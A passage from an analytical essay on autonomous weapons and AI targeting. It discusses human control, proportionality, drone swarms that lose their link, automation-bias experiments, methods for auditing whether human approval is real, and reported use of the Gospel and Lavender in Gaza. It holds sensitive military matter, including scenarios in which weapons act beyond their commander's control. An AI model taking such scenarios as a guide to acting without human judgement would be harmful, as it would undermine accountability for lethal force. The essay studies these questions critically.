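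Mines, which do not deliberate either, are a poor example for defenders of autonomous weapons. Heyns counts the lack of deliberation among the reasons states banned landmines, and Sparrow, in an earlier paper, condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for who dies.

The artillery comparison is harder to answer. A gunner's shell differs from a mine because someone decided to fire at that place and moment, and could consider what was then known about who was there. That person considered the situation of those killed, though not each of them individually. If that is enough for artillery, it should be enough for an autonomous weapon sent against one position for a few minutes, but not for one that searches a district all afternoon. Heyns (2017) accepts that people remain in the "wider" decision-making loop when they activate an autonomous weapon, so the disagreement is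 about whether deliberation that far from the killing still counts.

The dignity argument can also lead to more deaths. Suppose an autonomous weapon would kill eight civilians in operations where soldiers would kill ten. Anyone who holds that only people may decide to kill must accept the two extra deaths. Heyns openly accepts this kind of consequence, since he calls the principle an overriding consideration. Asaro tries to avoid it by saying that a machine this good could advise a person instead. His answer works as long as the person has time to take the advice and a radio link to act on it.

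*Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who do the killing as well as the victims, because authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. This is plausible, but it would be an equally strong objection to having a human approve target after target from a screen.

### Does proportionality need a human at the time of attack?

The American law professor Michael Schmitt argued in a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch that autonomy does not in itself make a weapon unlawful. The Bundestag's research service takes the same view. In *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, the German defence journalist Thomas Wiegold (2026) quotes its conclusion that the law does not prescribe which decisions must involve a human. The outcome must comply with the law, and how much human involvement this requires depends mainly on what the weapon can do.

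Asaro, by contrast, thinks the law imposes a duty to consider the loss of human life, which is different from a duty to arrive at the right number. His example is the rule that civilians lose protection while they participate directly in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. Someone guarding a warehouse with a rifle might be a fighter or might be keeping out looters. Asaro concludes that the law's drafters had human readers in mind, and that a machine that sorted fighters from civilians perfectly would still not be doing what they asked.

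Asaro also wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from contradictory legal interpretations. Language models have made that claim much harder to defend. But he had already separated it from the moral question of whether a machine ought to decide, and his case now depends mostly on the moral argument. The legal texts give him some support. Heyns notes that the Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants to have a person in command, and that lawyers judge proportionality by what a reasonable military commander would do. But these texts do not settle when the commander must judge.

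Proportionality compares expected harm with anticipated advantage. This is a forecast, which even a pilot makes before the bomb lands. How long the forecast stays valid matters because, as Heyns observes, the value of a target changes constantly during a conflict. Suppose a commander sends a weapon after an ammunition truck at nine o'clock because destroying it would stop an assault planned for noon. At ten, the enemy cancels the assault. The truck looks the same to the weapon's sensors, but destroying it is now worth much less, and a civilian death that was proportionate at nine may be excessive.

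The duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful also supports Asaro's position, because someone must be able to notice that the attack is unlawful. A force might reply that the law requires only what is feasible, and that stopping the attack was not feasible once the weapon was out of contact. That reply is weak if the commander could have chosen a weapon that she could recall.

The better reading seems to be that the law allows a person to make the evaluation beforehand, but only for a place and period in which the facts behind it are likely to hold. Heyns similarly suggests that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, while one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a soldier might not. As the German law professor Christian Marxsen concludes in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026), how much control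 the law requires still needs to be defined more precisely.

### The case for handing over the decision

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known humanitarian case for autonomous weapons. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, which machines don't feel, and that a machine can take risks nobody would ask of a person. Heyns, although a critic, finds this partly persuasive. A soldier who meets an unknown figure in the dark may shoot to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon.

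Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each intended action against coded rules and block whatever the law or the commander's orders prohibited. Heyns notes that if such machines obeyed the law better than soldiers do, there might be an obligation to use them. Some human rights groups have argued similarly that forces that have precision bombs should use them instead of less accurate ones.

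The governor can apply a rule only to what the sensors recognise. "Do not fire on anyone who is surrendering" takes one line of code, but recognising a surrender is much harder, and Heyns lists it among the tasks that would be difficult for robots. Asaro adds that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger without automating the decision. However, it removes only some of the pressures that cause mistakes. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes remote drone pilots whose fatigue, distress and mental overload slow their reactions and lead to more errors.

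Heyns himself objects that soldiers sometimes show mercy that the law does not require. A machine built to meet the legal minimum would never exceed it. He also worries that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will go to war more readily. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in each conflict by 30 per cent but led to 50 per cent more conflicts, total deaths would rise by 5 per cent. Nobody knows either figure, so comparing error rates in single engagements cannot establish whether autonomous weapons would save lives overall.

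The practical case for delegation is stronger. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that some decisions, especially in air combat, would have to be made faster than a human can make them. He also expected enemies to attack the radio links between weapons and their supervisors, since this could disable a whole robot force at once. Once one state could field weapons that worked without supervision, he argued, every other state would have a powerful incentive to do the same. Sparrow meant these predictions as a warning, but a defence ministry could take them as reasons to acquire such weapons.

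Refusing AI has risks too. If jamming defeats a force's guided drones, it may shell the same village with unguided artillery, which needs no radio link and has a human in charge throughout. Müller expects autonomous weapons would probably reduce suffering overall, and in a case like this he could well be right. In other cases, comparing them with cruder weapons is misleading because, as Heyns points out, where the public would not support sending troops, the real alternative to an unmanned attack may be no attack.

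### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners have answered these arguments by demanding "meaningful human control", often without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers the most detailed philosophical account. It argues that being in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little, and that control does not always require someone to be close to the action.

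Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control what they do if the process behind it responds to good reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help outside fails to respond to reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but not to their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and its users as one such process and set two conditions for it.

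**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and would still do so if the facts were different. For example, it must be able to detect whether there are children at the target, and if there are, the commander's reason for sparing them must change what the weapon does.

A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A detector that had learned to recognise rocket launchers by the camouflage netting over them would have the same fault, and nobody might notice until it mistook a farmer's truck shaded by netting for a launcher.

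**Tracing** means that the system's acts lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

The same person must understand both how the weapon behaves and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, but assume that checking for tractors is the commander's job. The commander accepts responsibility but believes the weapon can tell them apart. The condition fails even though everyone acted in good faith. Training the commander on the weapon's known errors might fix this, but just putting her name on a form would not. Santoni de Sio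 and van den Hoven doubt, however, that commanders today can master everything they would need to know, including whether an enemy could tamper with the software.

The account has limits as a practical standard. It requires people to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond but does not specify one, and people may disagree about whose reasons count. It also does not guarantee lawful conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to attack a town satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly to blame.

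### Judging at the moment and judging beforehand

A person exercises *active* judgement by assessing a particular target at the time of the attack and being able to refuse the strike. *Prior* judgement means deciding in advance what type of target a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) argues that prior judgement does not amount to a decision to use force, because sensor processing then determines what is attacked, when and where. Eckert's *Autonome Waffen* (2026) reports that Germany's government, by contrast, considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human interaction.

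Legal scholars are divided in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Asaro, who requires a human decision close in time to each attack, with Roorda, who thinks NATO's targeting procedures can provide enough control even if nobody takes part in the engagement. They accept Roorda's principle but do not share his assumption that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons.

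Active judgement by an officer with ten seconds and a blurred picture may be worse than prior judgement by a staff that spent two days studying an empty stretch of desert. But active judgement can take account of new information, while prior judgement depends on nothing important changing. The chance of such a change can be roughly estimated. If civilians arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that at least one arrives during a mission of *T* hours is 1 − e^(−*λT*). The rates below are invented.

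| Place | Average rate of arrivals | Length of mission | Chance that a civilian arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open plain | One in 100 hours | 2 hours | 2% |
| Village road | One per hour | 2 hours | 86% |
| Village road | One per hour | 10 minutes | 15% |
| City street | One per minute | 10 seconds | 15% |

Ten seconds in the city street carry the same risk as ten minutes on the village road, so a limit on duration does little to limit risk without a limit on place. A two-hour limit for every autonomous weapon, though cautious on the plain, would be reckless in the village. Tighter limits also make prior judgement more like active judgement. For example, permission to strike one identified vehicle within the next ten seconds is close to an ordinary order to fire.

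### A ship's missile defence

Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 28 kilometres away, skimming the sea at 850 metres per second. It will hit in 33 seconds. An officer could approve one interception in that time, but probably not eight against missiles arriving together from several directions. Requiring approval for each interception would mean accepting that some missiles get through.

Prior judgement works well for a ship's missile defences. The captain turns on the automatic mode when an attack is likely, restricts it to a sector that the crew has checked for other traffic, and can turn it off. The incoming missile has nobody on board, so the dignity argument barely applies. Asaro himself leaves open whether a ban should exempt missile defences. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* allows full autonomy for some defensive systems that attack objects, but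 limits it for lethal ones.

Tracking is good but not perfect. The captain cares whether something is about to hit the ship, and the software uses speed, height and course as indicators of that. If it ignores everything slower than 400 metres per second, it will spare an airliner flying at 250, but it will also ignore a missile flying at 300. A height limit separates these two much better, but the software could still mistake a rescue helicopter flying just above the waves for a missile. Tracing is easier to satisfy, because the captain has trained on the system, knows about the helicopter problem and will have to answer for any mistake.

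Unlike shooting down a missile, shooting down a crewed aircraft kills people, and the pilot may be lost or trying to surrender. An aircraft also usually leaves more time to decide, so the captain can reasonably reserve the decision to fire on one for a person.

### A loitering munition over a city

Suppose a force sends a loitering munition over a city to look for mobile air-defence launchers. In one version, an operator watches the video and must confirm each attack. In the other, the munition may attack any launcher it finds within a four-square-kilometre area over the next hour.

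The autonomous version fails on nearly every count. By the figures in the table, a civilian is almost certain to come near the target during the hour. The munition may correctly recognise the launcher but fail to detect what matters most to the commander, such as people queuing for water beside it or a family sheltering underneath. Tracking then fails, because the munition responds to the vehicle but not to her reasons for holding fire. Tracing fails too if the manufacturer tested the detector on open ground, because she may not know how it performs among delivery vans and rubble. To comply with the law, she would have to refuse to launch.

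An operator who watches the video can see the queue and wait. Active judgement is most valuable here, because the relevant facts change by the minute and many are hard to list in advance. The operator still needs a clear picture, enough time and a working link.

If the link breaks during the final dive, the operator has already judged the target, and the munition flies on alone for a few seconds. Wiegold quotes the Bundestag's research service, which reports conditions from the legal debate for such cases. The weapon should be confined to a specific target that someone identified beforehand, within an extremely narrow radius and time window. It should switch itself off or return safely when it reaches either limit, and behave predictably after a sensor failure. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich told Wiegold that loitering munitions therefore pose no control problem if forces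 use them correctly.

Sauer's conclusion is reasonable for the final dive, although, as in the farmhouse case, nobody can then call off the attack. It does not apply to a munition that loses its link while still searching, because nobody has judged a target yet. If the munition flew on, a supervised weapon would become an autonomous one without anybody having decided that it should. Partly autonomous weapons that lose contact usually crash or destroy themselves, according to the research service, but this can also kill people if it happens over a city.

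### A swarm that has lost its link

Suppose a commander sends 30 drones against a column of 12 armoured vehicles on a country road. She has looked at the column and judged the attack lawful. Jamming then cuts her link to the whole swarm.

If the drones can still communicate with each other, they can divide the vehicles among themselves and stop when all 12 are burning. If they cannot, several drones will attack some vehicles and none will attack others. Drones that find no target may keep searching beyond the column. Suppose each of the 30 drones has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one before its time runs out. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone does so is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent, so a risk that seems acceptable for one drone may be unacceptable for 30.

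Communication between the drones creates a different danger. If each drone acts on the others' reports, one that mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle can draw four more onto the same farmer. Zampaglione and colleagues call this kind of problem emergent behaviour, in which a complex system acts in ways that nobody programmed. It makes errors hard to trace, because an engineer may fully understand the single drone and the commander may understand the column, but neither can predict what thirty drones will do when they have lost contact with her and can still communicate with each other.

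Proportionality also becomes harder to judge, because the harm from separate strikes adds up. Each strike might be acceptable alone, but the commander judged the attack as a whole, and each drone may have no count of the people the others have killed. The crews may also climb out and surrender, like the soldiers in Sparrow's example. Unless the drones can recognise surrender, they will keep attacking, and the commander can no longer order them to stop.

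Judgement made in advance can solve part of this problem. Before the link breaks, the commander can assign each drone to one identified vehicle and limit the total number of attacks. Unassigned drones would leave or come down in an empty field. Assigned drones might continue for a minute, within a few hundred metres of where she last saw the column. These limits would keep the drones from searching for new targets and converging on the tractor, but they would not protect a crew that surrendered during that minute.

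A stricter rule would make every drone break off as soon as it lost contact. That would protect the surrendering crew, but an enemy who knew the rule could defeat the swarm with a jammer, and the commander might turn to artillery instead. On an empty road, letting the drones act on their own for a minute against vehicles she has already identified seems defensible. If the column had reached a town when the drones lost contact, they should break off, even though this would give the enemy good reason to drive into towns.

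## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation still decide?

An operator who watches a target on video and holds fire when civilians appear is plainly exercising judgement. This is less clear for an officer who goes through a list of targets proposed by software and approves nearly all of them. Armed forces count the approval as the decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by the American admiral Brad Cooper: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

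The tracking condition suggests checking this by asking whether the officer would probably have refused the recommendation if it had been wrong. In experiments, members of the public often followed bad advice from a machine. American cadets did so much less, and Israeli military personnel were warier of software than of human analysts. None of these experiments measured how often working targeting staff catch errors, and even a sceptical reviewer will miss errors without enough time or evidence.

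### Two early experiments

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's advice was random.

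When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online, and their first judgement on whether to fire in 61.9 and 66.7 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed 65.1 per cent of their answers when the machine's verdict appeared only in a text box, and 67.9 per cent when it came from a talking humanoid.

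These participants could not check the advice, because the symbol was gone and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. Those who deferred had also been less sure to begin with. It is reasonable to give weight to a second opinion when your own memory is shaky, and they could not have known that this advice was random. The experiment is good evidence that people defer when they cannot verify, but weaker evidence about analysts who can go back to the video.

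Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

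People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Some of the AI's advice was correct, so these rates show how readily people follow an AI, not how often it misleads them.

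### Cadets and serving personnel

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds where it gave any, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. About half of that advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, adjusted for age, sex and other differences.

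Some of that gap could reflect skill at the task. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. In the statistical model, however, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and the cadets' 3.9 per cent is based on only 20 mistakes.

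Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject software's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The figure probably exaggerates the problem. If the AI's advice was correct in only half the rounds, cadets would have rejected it in nearly nine-tenths of the rounds where it was correct. That is plausible only if the count includes many cadets who already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to change.

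*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared once participants received more detailed information, Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

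This is the best evidence so far that soldiers do not automatically approve machine recommendations. But refusing more strikes because software proposed them is different from identifying the bad ones. A reviewer who rejected an extra tenth of the software's nominations at random would show aversion to the software but catch errors only by chance. The comparison also uses trust in human analysts as its baseline, and soldiers may trust analysts too much. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

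The newer experiments do not confirm the heavy deference that Holbrook and colleagues found. They don't refute it either, because the cadets in the easier rounds could check the advice against the picture, which Holbrook's participants could not do. I would interpret a third kind of study, on attitudes, even more cautiously.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, and when people kept some control and international bodies oversaw its use. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured what officers say they would trust, and an officer with sensible views about AI can still miss its errors at the end of a shift.

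### What the tasks leave out

Targeting staff may have days to study a file, while participants in the aircraft test had seconds. They can also ask a colleague or request another drone pass. But they work long shifts under commanders who want results, and some have lost friends to the enemy. Participants in an experiment know that nobody will die, and may also know that somebody is watching how careful they are.

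Another difference is the error rate. About half the advice in the laboratory was wrong, and an armed force is unlikely to buy software that inaccurate. But reviewers can perform worse with better software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 sound nominations in a row may not check the next one carefully.

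The aircraft test also measured only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert, or the effect of filters that remove options before a commander sees them. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes such filtering from ordinary automation bias, in which the commander at least sees the alternatives. The advice in these tests was also brief and scripted, so they reveal little about a language model that can answer a reviewer's doubts with a fluent argument, true or not.

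### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal (2004). Breaking Defense counts 11 targets that Patriot units fired at, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of engagements.

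Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as having automated operations with a human override. The override did not save these crews. In a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That design suited heavy missile attacks, but there were many friendly aircraft over Iraq. The panel concluded that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with other sensors.

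According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking everything else in the air had deteriorated. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades on Patriot, wrote in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2017) that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

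Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) disputes the emphasis on crews and Army culture, and traces the accidents to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who developed the software. Both explanations can be true, but the remedies differ. More alert operators might have questioned a false alarm, and better software development might have prevented it.

Overriding a machine can also get people killed. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Ding counts the disaster as a software failure. On either account, telling the *Vincennes* crew to trust the machine less would have been poor advice, though it might have helped the Patriot crews.

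### How long can reviewers spend on each target?

Four reviewers who each work 12 hours a day without breaks have a total of 2,880 minutes. That allows about 29 minutes per target if software nominates 100 targets a day, and less than three minutes if it nominates 1,000. Some disputed press reports describe even shorter reviews in Gaza.

A reviewer with 29 minutes can replay the video, check the date of an intercepted message and ask who else uses the building. Three minutes might be enough to confirm that a target is a tank, but hardly enough to find out whether a man is still a fighter.

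Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and that the reviewers also reject 5 per cent of the sound ones by mistake. The table shows what they approve. All the figures are invented.

| Review | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets approved | Share of approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
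| Two independent reviews, each catching 30% | 49 | 812 | 5.7% |

Weak review removes some errors, but the approved list is not much better than the original. A higher volume of nominations makes this worse because it brings more errors and leaves reviewers less time to catch them. If a tenth of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors at 100 nominations a day, two wrong targets get through. If the rush at 1,000 a day cuts the catch rate to 30 per cent, 70 get through, which is 35 times as many.

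Armed forces usually adopt this software to gain speed or save staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that with Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, a team of 20 did work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. In a U.S. Air Force wargame, AI tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. A force could use the time it saves for checking, but if it uses that time for more targets, the minutes per target do not increase.

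Besides catching errors, review is a chance to decide against a lawful strike. The law does not require commanders to attack every lawful target, and they have often held back, sometimes only because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. Shereshevsky worries that software removes this restraint. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that generates 50 in a day. A reviewer with three minutes will probably check that a strike is allowed without considering whether it is worth carrying out.

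### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Explanations are the most popular remedy. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that they reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Whether that makes strikes safer depends on the software, because reviewers who are less averse to its recommendations will approve more bad ones as well as good ones unless they can tell them apart. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that pushed people to verify the output independently worked best. An explanation should therefore lead the reviewer to the original image or message.

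Some suppliers make stronger claims about human control. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Whitepaper zur ethischen Verantwortung beim Einsatz von KI in der militärischen Aufklärung* (2025) announces a study with the German sensor company HENSOLDT and states that transparent decisions, clear control mechanisms and explainable AI always preserve human control. This claim rests on an analysis of three uses, such as guarding a military camp, and the experiments do not support the word "always".

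Some evidence supports displaying the software's uncertainty. West Point cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. In service, a confident label on a badly calibrated system would mislead the officers who pay attention to it.

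A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. In the table, two independent reviews lower the share of wrong targets from 7.6 to 5.7 per cent. If both reviewers look at the same fused picture and miss the same 70 errors, the second review removes none of them. A second review also needs extra staff. If the original four staff review all 1,000 nominations twice, they have less than a minute and a half for each review.

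People may also follow a second opinion as readily as the first. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of them changed their choice, at almost the same rate for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, but only about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study could not measure errors, but the result suggests that the order of advice can affect a decision. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time. For a target file, that could mean showing the case for and against a strike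 side by side.

The evidence for training is promising but indirect. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they were not randomly assigned to attend, so something other than their training may explain the difference. Their scores for knowledge and experience of AI did not explain it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI followed it most readily, so short courses may make people rely on it more. The content of training also matters. Patriot operators had plenty of training, but some of it taught them to trust the software.

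Even less evidence supports enforced delay. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which overtrust fell when people were made to think first, through measures such as a pause before the advice appeared or showing advice only on request, but the task was planning healthy meals. In Holbrook's own experiments, participants could take as long as they liked to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. More time would not have let them see the missing symbol again. A delay is useful when the reviewer can act during it, for example by calling for another sensor.

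Recording refusals is mainly a way to learn from mistakes. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that designated officers in military units document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, much as the services already report accidents. Records of refusals would add cases in which a person thought the software was wrong, and engineers could check whether the person was right. Approvals should require written reasons too, so that refusing does not take more work than approving.

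### How could an armed force show that approval is real?

The refusal rate is the easiest figure to collect. A rate near zero over thousands of nominations is suspicious unless the software is almost perfect. But a higher rate is weak evidence that reviewers can tell wrong nominations from sound ones. In the example, reviewers who catch 30 per cent of errors refuse 75 of 1,000 nominations, 30 wrong and 45 sound. Refusing 75 at random would give the same 7.5 per cent refusal rate, and the approved list would still be 10 per cent wrong.

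Planted errors give better information. Supervisors add files they know are wrong, such as one with an outdated address or one that labels a drilling rig as a launcher, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons. The supervisors must remove every planted file before the list goes any further. They also need to plant enough files for a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 8 out of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent. If they catch 40 out of 50, the range narrows to about 67 to 89 per cent.

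Supervisors should also plant files without errors, since a reviewer who rejected every file would catch every error. They also need to keep the planted errors rare and realistic. Reviewers who expect an error in every tenth file will be more alert than usual, so the test will overstate how well they normally perform. Some of that extra alertness may be useful if the tests continue throughout a campaign.

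Another test would show whether reviewers base their approval on the recommendation or the evidence. Two groups of reviewers receive the same files, but only one group sees the software's recommendations. If that group approves 95 per cent and the other approves 70 per cent, the software has changed the outcome for at least a quarter of the files. That may be an improvement if the recommendations are good, which supervisors can check by including files whose correct answer they know.

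Review times are useful alongside these tests. An average of about two minutes could come from 900 approvals that took five seconds each and 100 reviews that took 20 minutes each, so the force should look at the whole distribution. It should also record whether reviewers opened the original evidence. A reviewer who approved a recommendation in four seconds without opening the video did not judge the target, though a longer review with the video open doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about it.

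All these measures cover only nominations that reached a reviewer. To find what the software left out, somebody has to search a random sample of the unmarked material by hand. In the farmhouse example, that would mean examining some of the 4,941 trucks that never appeared on the commander's screen. Only one launcher is among them, so a sample of 500 would have about a one in ten chance of including it.

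## What has AI done in targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran?

None of the armed forces fighting in Gaza, Ukraine or Iran has published tests of how well its reviewers catch targeting errors, so outsiders have to rely on official statements, leaks and accounts from people who used the systems. These suggest that software in Gaza and Iran helped to propose targets, which people then approved, sometimes after very little checking. In Ukraine, a pilot usually picks the target and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. The drone is more autonomous than the weapons used in Gaza and Iran, but much less time usually passes between the human decision and the strike.

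### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used one program, the Gospel, to propose buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to mark people, according to reporting summarised by Common Dreams.

The Gospel is the better documented of the two, because the Israeli military has described it. In November 2023 the military said on its website that the program extracts intelligence automatically and gives a human researcher a recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the military until January 2023, said in an interview before the war that staff used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the machine produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked about half of them. The military reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or roughly 430 a day, but did not say how many came from the Gospel.

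Most public information about Lavender comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They described a program that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. +972 Magazine also found that the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had argued for such a machine in a 2021 book written under a pen name.

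According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and concluded that about 90 per cent were correct, and the army then allowed wide use of the lists. At that error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed would have been wrongly identified. This figure does not measure how many civilians were killed by mistake, since Israel did not attack everyone on the list and many civilians died in attacks on someone else. It may also be too low, because when commanders wanted more targets, the officers said, they used a broader definition of a militant, and the list began to include police officers and civil-defence workers. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

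Officers usually spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. The check would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a fighter's name or had inherited his phone.

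Abraham told Democracy Now! that another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked people and was designed to help strike them at home at night. The officers also said the army had decided in advance to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Software estimated how many people were in a house by scaling down the number who had lived there before the war. If half the neighbourhood had left, it counted a house of ten as five. But families tend to leave together, so such a house was likely to hold ten people or none.

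The Israeli military rejected this account. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reported the military's statement that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are tools for analysts. The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

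Both descriptions of the software could fit a program that cross-references phone records and produces a score. The main disagreement is over whether analysts did the independent examination that the rules required, which cannot be determined from a description of the software.

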